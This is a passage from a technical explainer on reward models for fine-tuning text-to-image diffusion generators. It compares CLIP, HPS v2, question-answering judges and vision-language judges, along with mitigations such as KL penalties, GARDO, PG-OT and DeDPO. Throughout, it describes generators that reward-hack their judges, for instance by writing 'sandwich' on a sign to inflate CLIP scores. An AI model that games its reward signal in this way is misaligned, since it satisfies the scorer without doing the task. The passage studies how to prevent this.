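All these measurements are automatic, and people supplied the labels, so the experiment tests stability more than resistance to a judge's errors. But the limit would directly address the compounding in D-Fusion. In the earlier sandwich example, freezing the reference after its first renewal would have kept the share of real sandwiches at its peak of 69%.

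Choosing the threshold is the hard part. Kang and colleagues set theirs by experiment at 0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.002 for Stable Diffusion XL. The distance can be the same for a generator that has learned to draw sandwiches and one that has learned to write the word "sandwich", so the developer still needs human judges or held-out scores to choose a safe value.

### Flattening the reference

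Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024), in *SEE-DPO*, argue that a KL penalty alone is not enough, because the original generator's images are already too similar and training makes them more so. They add a term for entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. In D3PO, the stepwise DPO of Yang and colleagues, the ideal generator then becomes:

p_best = p_ref^(1/(1+γ)) × exp( Q / (β(1+γ)) ) / Z

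As before, Q is the average final reward expected after a step, and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the new term. At γ = 0, this is the ordinary solution. At γ = 5, the value used for D3PO, the exponent on p_ref is one-sixth, so an outcome that the reference model makes a million times less likely than another is only ten times less likely under the flattened reference. The reward's influence is also one-sixth as strong.

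The derivation has a weak point. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variance, and the variance of each denoising step is usually fixed. Training therefore can't make the steps themselves more random. The new term still changes the loss by giving the reference model's predictions less weight, but experiments would have to show whether this makes the finished images more varied.

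Shekhar and colleagues trained D3PO with an aesthetic predictor as the judge. They also tested SPO, which uses a scorer that can rate partly noisy images. To measure diversity, they generated ten images per prompt and calculated the typical pixel-by-pixel difference between them. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.3745.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | CLIP cosine | Pixel diversity |
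|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3PO | 5.050 | −0.209 | 0.261 | 0.2455 |
| D3PO with the entropy term | 4.851 | −0.003 | 0.271 | 0.3052 |
| SPO | 4.702 | 0.191 | 0.249 | 0.4446 |
| SPO with the entropy term | 4.673 | 0.590 | 0.273 | 0.3983 |

For D3PO, adding the new term lowered the aesthetic score used in training but improved both other scores. It also restored a little under half of the lost diversity. The protection seems partial, since the images were still much less varied than the original model's.

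The SPO rows show why pixel diversity needs careful interpretation. Ordinary SPO has more of it than the untrained model, and the entropy term reduces it while the ImageReward and CLIP scores improve. SPO's high figure may partly reflect damage to the images, since noise, distortion or a change in brightness can also make two images differ in their pixels.

The method adds one setting, γ, and no extra network. Shekhar and colleagues report that it works over a wide range of γ. They did not use CLIP as a training judge, so the CLIP scores in the table are held-out evidence, though PickScore, SPO's judge, is derived from CLIP.

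### Penalising only the suspicious images

He and colleagues object that a uniform KL penalty slows learning because it also applies to images whose high scores are deserved. Their method, GARDO, penalises only images that the training score seems to overrate. It compares each image's rank under that score with its rank under two others, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor:

suspicion = win rate under the training score − average win rate under the other scores

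Suppose the reward is text accuracy, and an image beats 90% of the batch on it but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward. Its suspicion score is the first figure minus the average of the other two, or 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. At first, the KL penalty applies to the 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores. The program raises or lowers that share if suspicion moves outside its recent range.

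GARDO also renews the reference whenever the divergence passes a threshold, and at least once every 100 updates. To protect variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with DINOv3, so an exact duplicate gets an advantage of zero. It doesn't adjust images without a positive advantage, so the generator isn't rewarded for images that are merely strange.

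The table shows results with GenEval as the reward after 2,000 steps. The diversity column uses DINOv3 distances between images, not pixels.

| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | CLIP | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 28.4 | 15.60 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 28.7 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity step | 0.95 | 8.61 | 28.6 | 19.98 |
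| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 29.4 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. The uniform penalty protected the HPSv3 score better, but the GenEval score ended up much lower. In a separate test, models trained to draw one to nine objects were asked to draw ten. GARDO succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 28% without a penalty and 9% with a strong uniform penalty. These results give some support to the objection about slow learning.

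It is less certain that targeting the penalty explains the gain, because GARDO's average penalty was also less than half as strong. GARDO used a β of 0.04 on about a tenth of the images, while the uniform run in the table used 0.01 on all of them. Penalising a random tenth of the images would show how much the choice of images matters.

The CLIP column is a warning about evaluation. CLIP similarity rose slightly even in the unpenalised run, where HPSv3 fell by almost a third.

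Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes much of the collapse. In the experiments above, however, removing the division from the unpenalised run raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91. The division may matter more for rewards like HPS v2, whose scores lie closer together than GenEval's.

A longer run suggests that GARDO delays reward hacking. With text accuracy as the reward, accuracy rose from 0.92 at step 600 to 0.96 at step 1,400, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, ImageReward from 0.92 to 0.87 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. These losses are small, but they have no fixed limit because GARDO repeatedly renews its reference model.

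GARDO adds little computing time because the two extra scorers are small. If a developer used CLIP as the reward, the aesthetic predictor might share its errors, because the predictor takes CLIP's image vector as input. An image that all the scorers overrate gets a low suspicion score and escapes the penalty. The GARDO paper used CLIP only for evaluation.

### Combining scores whose errors differ

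Another approach is to train on several scores at once, so that an image must score well on all of them. DanceGRPO does this with CLIP and a version of HPS v2.

Averaging helps only as far as the errors differ. If two scores have errors of equal variance, and the correlation between the errors is ρ (rho), then:

variance of the average's error = (1 + ρ) / 2 × variance of one score's error

Averaging CLIP similarity with a second score of equal error variance halves that variance if the two scores' errors are uncorrelated. The variance falls by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, and does not fall if they are identical.

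Suppose a generator is trained on the average of CLIP and a second score, and writing "sandwich" on a sign raises an image's CLIP score by 0.02. If the second score drops by 0.03, the trick lowers the average, so training no longer rewards it. If the second score rises by 0.01, the trick still raises the average, and the generator learns it more slowly than it would from CLIP alone.

HPS v2 descends from CLIP, so they probably share some but not all errors. In the CLIP-only run, HPS v2 fell as CLIP rose, so adding HPS v2 to the reward would have countered some of that drift. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, CLIP likewise limited the garish colours that came from optimising for HPS v2.

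Weighting rewards equally doesn't guarantee that they have equal influence. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* tested an equally weighted mixture of CLIP, HPS v2, ICT and HP. The tuned model's images beat the original's 83% of the time on HPS v2 but only 47% of the time on CLIP. Three other sets of weights gave CLIP win rates of 44% to 47%.

The average CLIP similarity, by contrast, rises from 0.337 to 0.355 with the equal mixture. An average can rise while most images lose if a minority gain a lot. But the same pattern appears in models trained on the other scores without CLIP, so one of the two measurements may be unreliable.

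### Targets set separately for each prompt

The paper that made that comparison attributes reward hacking partly to using one target for every prompt. In its account, ordinary training minimises a constant C minus the weighted scores, but good images for some prompts can't score as high as C, so the generator learns to exploit the scoring.

The constant can't be the cause, because subtracting the scores from 5 or from 500 leads to the same updates. The difference is that a reachable target provides a point at which to stop training, which ordinary training lacks.

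Their method, PG-OT, sets such targets with a Pareto frontier. Before training, the original model makes 50 images for each prompt, and a program computes all four scores for each image. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. With two scores, an image at (0.32, 0.28) dominates one at (0.30, 0.27), but not one at (0.34, 0.25). The frontier consists of the images that no other image dominates.

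Training then moves the scores of new images towards the frontier. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, decides which target each image should approach:

cost = Σ (share of image i matched to target j) × ‖scores of i − scores of j‖²

In this phase, every target is a combination of scores that the original model has already produced, so the generator gains nothing from pushing one score far beyond their range.

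CLIP was still unsafe as a reward. At step 200, the GPT-4o check attributed damaged images to HPS v2, so the program removed that score and went back to step 100. At step 600, the check attributed pixelated textures and lost detail to CLIP, so the program removed CLIP too and went back to step 500. After step 800, training continued on ICT and HP alone, with new targets taken from the generator's own latest images.

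Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT's images to the original model's 76% of the time, and to those of one model trained on a mixture of four scores 80% of the time. These similar figures suggest that the mixture brought little visible improvement. They preferred PG-OT's images to those of a model trained on HP alone only 61% of the time, so much of PG-OT's success probably comes from training on a better score.

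PG-OT's images beat the original model's on all four scores 17.1% of the time, compared with 13.7% for HP alone and 8.1% for CLIP alone. Preparing the frontiers took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each update took 3% longer.

Dominance would also suit preference pairs. A developer could keep a pair only if the winner beats the loser on both CLIP and ImageReward, which is not built on CLIP. If the two scores were unrelated, this would discard about half of the pairs, and the generator would have to make twice as many images to produce the same number of pairs. But an image with the word "sandwich" written in it could then win only if it also scored higher on ImageReward.

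## Other judges in place of plain CLIP

A developer can replace CLIP with a judge that makes fewer errors, or at least different ones, instead of limiting the optimisation. Most of the alternatives cost more per image.

### Scorers trained on human choices

HPS v2 keeps CLIP's design and changes its weights. Wu and colleagues took OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 model, the same size as D-Fusion's judge, and trained it further on pairs of images in which a person had marked the better one. An image's score s is its cosine with the prompt, divided by CLIP's temperature τ. For two images:

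P(image 1 preferred) = exp(s_1) / ( exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) )

loss = −log P(the image the person chose)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with s as the reward. Suppose the cosines are 0.30 and 0.28 and τ is 0.01. The scores are then 30 and 28, and the first image has a 0.88 probability of being chosen. If the person chose the first image, the loss is 0.13 and the weights hardly change. If the person chose the second, the loss is 2.13, and the update raises the second image's cosine relative to the first's.

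Training HPS v2 took 4,000 updates of 128 pairs each, less than one pass through the 645,090 training comparisons. Most of the learning seems to have happened in the image network. Accuracy was 83.3% for the final model, 82.9% with all the text layers frozen, and 78.4% with all the image layers frozen. HPS v2 therefore probably learned more about which pictures people like than about how to interpret prompts, and there is little reason to expect it to handle word order much better than CLIP.

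Wu and colleagues tested HPS v2, PickScore (a version of CLIP trained on Pick-a-Pic) and ImageReward (built on BLIP) on the same pairs. The last two columns show how often each scorer matched a person's choice.

| Scorer | Human choices in its dataset | ImageReward pairs | HPD v2 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | none | 57.1% | 65.1% |
| ImageReward | 137,000 | 65.1% | 74.0% |
| PickScore | 584,000 | 62.9% | 79.8% |
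| HPS v2 | 798,000 | 65.7% | 83.3% |
| Another person | – | 65.3% | 78.1% |

HPS v2 can match a person's choices more often than another person does because it learned from many annotators, whose individual tastes partly cancel out. Its accuracy on HPD v2 is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the training settings that scored best on that test set. On the ImageReward pairs, which are more like those in online training, its 65.7% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.47 with a person's preference, more than twice the 0.22 for plain CLIP.

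Each scorer also learns the biases of its dataset. In Pick-a-Pic, prompts that occur more than 50 times make up 4.7% of the distinct prompts but 34.9% of the comparisons, so a few popular requests have a large influence on PickScore. ImageReward's prompts favor certain art styles. HPS v2 probably learned to prioritize looks over matching the prompt, as its annotators did.

HPS v2's test results also suggest that it may be less reliable on images optimised for CLIP. The test set contains images from nine generators and a set of real photographs. In 39 of the 45 possible pairings of these sources, HPS v2 matched people more often than the annotators matched one another. The other six all involve VQGAN+CLIP, which makes a picture by repeatedly adjusting it to raise its CLIP score. When VQGAN+CLIP was paired with VQ-Diffusion, HPS v2 was right only 51.5% of the time, although annotators agreed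 with each other 65.3% of the time. HPS v2 may have inherited some of the errors that VQGAN+CLIP exploits. But it shows no such weakness on images from FuseDream, which also searches for images with CLIP, except when they are paired with VQGAN+CLIP images, so the explanation is uncertain.

*HPSv3* replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that, unlike CLIP, processes the image and the prompt together, so it can relate particular words to particular parts of the picture. HPSv3 also gives each image a normal distribution of scores instead of a single number, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both distributions. If two images have average scores 2 apart and no spread, the probability that the higher-scoring image is preferred is 0.88. With a standard deviation of 2 for each image, it drops to about 0.73. The predicted preference for a close pair can therefore be uncertain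 even when the two averages differ.

Between 9 and 19 people judged each annotated pair, and their average agreement was 76.5%, up from 59.9% in HPD v2. Training used the annotated pairs with annotator confidence above 95%, plus choices recorded from Midjourney users. The confidence filter gives cleaner labels but removes many close comparisons, which are common when both images come from the same generator.

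HPS v2 takes as much compute to run as plain CLIP with ViT-H/14, since only the weights differ. The human labels are expensive to collect, but developers can download the finished scorer for free. Image generators can still exploit HPS v2, as the over-saturated images from training against it showed.

### Asking questions about the image

TIFA, a metric from 2023, uses several questions about each prompt. A vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers.

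For "the person on the right of the dog", there might be three questions, all with "yes" as the correct answer.

| Image | Is there a person? | Is there a dog? | Is the person to the right of the dog? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to the right of a dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| Person to the left of a dog | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 |
| Dog alone | No | Yes | No | 0.33 |

The first two images contain the same things, so their CLIP similarities may be almost equal, and a change in the background could decide which one scores higher. The third question separates them directly. A developer can also see from the answers what went wrong, which isn't possible with a single cosine.

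VQAScore is the probability that a visual question-answering model answers "yes" to a single question, in effect "Does this image show the person on the right of the dog?" This allows finer distinctions than TIFA's three questions, which produce only four possible scores and would leave many ties among 16 images. Unlike TIFA, however, VQAScore doesn't identify which part of the prompt failed.

Both methods depend on correct answers. If a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three correct only 73% of the time. The prompt can also be ambiguous. When a dog faces the viewer, its own right is on the viewer's left, and splitting the prompt into questions doesn't settle which side the user meant.

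In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini's judgments matched people's 83% of the time, which is encouraging for this kind of judge. That figure is not directly comparable with CLIP's 57%, because deciding whether an image meets a stated requirement is easier than predicting which of two pictures someone will like.

More questions take more computation, although a program can write them before training starts. *Visual Jev Rewards* (2026), which trains a generator to put several subjects in one image, uses GPT-5.4 to write the questions in advance. A smaller local model then answers the same questions for every new image. As a rough guide to the added time, training in the B²-DiffuRL experiments took about 44 hours longer with the description-based judge than with CLIP, or about six seconds more per image if both runs scored 25,600 images.

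An, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AGFSync*, used questions to label pairs for DPO. For each prompt, the generator made eight images, and a program paired the best with the worst according to this score:

score = 0.35 × questions + 0.55 × CLIP + 0.10 × aesthetics

All three parts are scored from 0 to 100. CLIP has the largest weight but probably not the largest influence, because CLIP similarities vary so little. A cosine difference of 0.03 between two images is 3 points on the CLIP scale and adds 1.65 to the total, while one extra correct answer out of five adds 7. Only a cosine difference of almost 0.13 would outweigh that answer.

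Across three versions of Stable Diffusion, the trained models' images scored higher than the original models' images an average of 57.2% of the time on CLIP and 66.7% on aesthetics. The training judge used both kinds of score, so these win rates are weak evidence of whether the questions helped.

Fixed questions leave everything else about the image unchecked. A person and a dog on a blank background, both badly drawn, could pass all three. Lettering can also mislead these models, as it did in the experiment by Black and colleagues. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether an image shows a dog, even if it shows only a sign reading "dog".

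### Vision-language models as general judges

A vision-language model can also rate a whole image or choose between two. UnifiedReward, trained on a large collection of human comparisons, does both. *T2I-Eval-R1* (2025) notes that UnifiedReward also explains each preference in writing. These explanations can help a developer find mistakes, though a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the choice was right.

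Recent developer reports show a move towards these judges. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes large-scale DPO followed by a smaller amount of GRPO with a reward model. For the next version, Xu, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen vision-language models into separate judges of alignment, aesthetics and portraits (*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, 2026). *Seedream 4.0* (2025) cites ImageReward and RewardDance, a method for scaling up reward models, but citations alone don't establish which judge its developers used.

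The Qwen alignment judge checks requirements in order of priority:

1. The right objects, in the right numbers.
2. Colour, size, shape and material.
3. Positions.
4. Actions and poses.

An image that fails the most important checks gets a low score even if the rest is good. For the prompt "the person on the right of the dog", a missing dog would lower the score more than a person on the wrong side. The portrait judge checks for faults such as the wrong number of fingers, which plain CLIP can easily miss.

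The judges give ratings from 1 to 5, and the reward is the average rating weighted by the model's probabilities:

reward = Σ (rating × probability of that rating)

The reward is the model's expected rating, so if the model gives a probability of 0.1 to a rating of 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the reward is 4.2. Xu and colleagues compared this with a judge trained on pairs of images and report that the rating-based judge led to better images with fewer faults. They suggest that ratings record how good an image is, not only which of two is better. Their evidence is a visual comparison on a few prompts, and the two groups of annotators had different instructions, so the result doesn't settle whether ratings are better in general.

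The trained model scored 78 Elo points higher than its base model in a text-to-image arena, which corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons between the two. The gain also includes the effect of a later stage that merged separately trained models.

*PromptEcho* (2026) avoids human labels and reward-model training by taking its reward from an existing model, Qwen3-VL-32B. A developer can swap in a better model when one appears. The drawback is that Qwen3-VL-32B needs much more computation than CLIP. It has 32 billion weights, compared with roughly 0.6 billion in ViT-H/14's image network, so it does about 50 times as much arithmetic for each piece of the image it processes.

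*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that labels from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, matched human preferences on about 80% of held-out pairs, while CLIP's matched on about 50%, no better than guessing. One of the paper's two datasets was filtered to favour pairs with large differences in PickScore, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be lower.

Reward hacking remains a risk even when a judge agrees better with humans. Training on UnifiedReward's scores, for example, produced dark images, and a Qwen judge that never changes during training could also fail to detect some flaws.

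### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

Pham and colleagues accept that a machine judge makes mistakes and use a smaller set of human labels to correct for them. A machine labels every pair, and people label a random sample. If ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair with a given label, then:

DeDPO loss = average of ℓ(machine label) over all pairs + average of [ ℓ(human label) − ℓ(machine label) ] over the human-labelled pairs

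Suppose there are four similar pairs, each with the person on the correct side in one image and on the wrong side in the other. The machine picks the wrong image all four times, and a human judge checks one pair. Let q be the generator's implied probability that the correct image wins, assumed to be the same for all four pairs. The first average is −log(1 − q), and the second is −log q + log(1 − q). Their sum is −log q, the same loss as if people had labelled all four pairs correctly.

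If the machine's labels are all correct, the second average is zero and the method uses those labels unchanged. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the whole set, the two machine terms cancel on average however bad the machine's labels are, which leaves the loss that human labels would have given.

The correction can be too small or too large in any one sample. Errors that fall only on the unchecked pairs go uncorrected, while an error on the checked pair is counted four times, because that pair stands for all four. DeDPO therefore replaces the judge's systematic errors with sampling noise, which grows when the machine labels are poor.

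A second proof shows that, under certain conditions, those errors affect the trained generator by no more than a term that grows with the fourth power of the judge's error. Halving the judge's error therefore cuts that term to a sixteenth. One condition is that the judge learned from separate data, which is possible for CLIP and Qwen but not for a generator labelling its own training pairs.

The experiments used 1,250 human-labelled pairs and 3,750 machine-labelled ones. FiFA is the filtered dataset mentioned above. The table gives PickScore on the PartiPrompts list.

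| Dataset and generator | 1,250 human pairs only | CLIP labels added, DPO | CLIP labels added, DeDPO | Qwen labels added, DPO | Qwen labels added, DeDPO | 5,000 human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.76 | 21.46 | 21.90 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA, Stable Diffusion XL | 22.57 | 22.50 | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPD v2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.61 | 21.53 | 21.60 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
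| HPD v2, Stable Diffusion XL | 22.48 | 22.45 | 22.44 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

In all four rows, adding CLIP's labels without correction gave worse results than using the human pairs alone. DeDPO recovered most of the loss, but CLIP's labels improved on the human pairs alone only in the first row. Qwen's labels were more useful, and with DeDPO they worked about as well as a full set of human labels.

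Most of these differences are small, and no people judged the images. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared Stable Diffusion XL images for 200 prompts. On general preference, it chose DeDPO's images about 57% of the time and those of the fully human-labelled model 27–31% of the time. The two models were similar on prompt alignment.

DeDPO works with a fixed set of pairs. In online training, its guarantee would require people to label a new random sample every round, because the generator's images keep changing. D-Fusion uses 320 pairs a round, so checking a quarter of them would mean 80 comparisons a round, or 3,200 over 40 rounds. At 36 seconds each, that would take about 32 hours, compared with 128 hours to rate every image.

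### Letting the generator rank its own images

*SAIL* (Self-Amplified Iterative Learning) uses no outside judge after the start. It first trains the generator with DPO on 50,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic, about 6% of the collection. DPO leaves an implied reward in the generator's own probabilities, and SAIL uses it to rank new images. The program adds noise to an image, asks the tuned generator and a reference copy to predict that noise, and compares their squared errors:

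self-assigned reward = (β / 2) × ( reference copy's error − tuned generator's error )

An image gets a high reward if training has made the generator better at reconstructing it. The program averages this reward over ten random choices of noise and step. In each round, it makes eight images per prompt, pairs the best with the worst, mixes in some of the original human pairs and trains again.

With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ImageReward score rose from −0.01 to 0.07 after training on the human pairs, and to 0.23 after three rounds of self-ranking. Ordinary DPO on the full collection reached 0.21. SAIL had a slightly lower PickScore than ordinary DPO, at 21.00 compared with 21.07. These are all automatic scores, so it is unclear how much better the images would look to people.

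This method replaces CLIP's errors with any the generator made in learning from the 50,000 choices, and each round can reinforce them. When the researchers left out the human pairs, images from different seeds became more alike while the self-assigned rewards rose. PickScore fell from 20.89 to 20.86 in the second round, instead of rising to 20.95 as it did with the pairs. A generator can therefore exploit its own judgement as well as CLIP's, but including the human pairs limits this.

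### Learning from a damaged prompt

*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DDSPO, a method that builds its training signal from two contrasting sets of denoising predictions instead of ranking images. In the version that needs no labels, the reference model produces one set from the full prompt and the other after a program has deleted 40–70% of the prompt's tokens.

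The generator in training always gets the full prompt. Let D_full be the squared distance between its prediction and the reference model's full-prompt prediction, and D_damaged the squared distance to the damaged-prompt prediction. The loss at each step is:

loss = −log sigmoid( β × ( D_damaged − D_damaged at the start − D_full ) )

The loss falls when the generator moves away from the damaged-prompt prediction and stays close to the full-prompt one. Classifier-free guidance also exaggerates the effect of the prompt, but DDSPO builds the change into the weights.

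With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the GenEval score rose from 0.42 to 0.50, while ordinary DPO on the same automatically made pairs reached 0.48. With Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, it rose from 0.71 to 0.74. The training did not use GenEval, so these gains are better evidence of alignment than a rise in the judge's own score would be. But FID for Stable Diffusion 1.4 worsened from 13.1 to 16.4, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to the difference between their training images and the photographs used for comparison.

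DDSPO has no score for the generator to exploit, but it depends on how well the original model understands the prompt. Deleting "right" from "the person on the right of the dog" helps only if it changes the model's prediction in a useful way. Deleting words also never produces "the dog on the right of the person", so the generator doesn't learn directly from the mistake it is most likely to make.

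### Where plain CLIP is still a reasonable choice

Plain CLIP is still a sensible judge for short runs on prompts where the usual fault in the images is a missing object. It fits alongside the generator on an ordinary graphics card and needs no questions or new labels. It also isn't trained on general preferences, and such training probably hurt PickScore on the train-window prompt.

CLIP can also reduce the number of images a slower judge has to check. A question-answering model that takes six seconds per image would need over an hour to check all 640 images in a D-Fusion round, longer than the round itself. If CLIP first removed three-quarters of them, mostly images missing the person or the dog, the slower model could check positions in the remaining 160 in about 16 minutes. The training pairs would then come from images that contain both objects, and the slower model would decide which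 ones have the person on the correct side.
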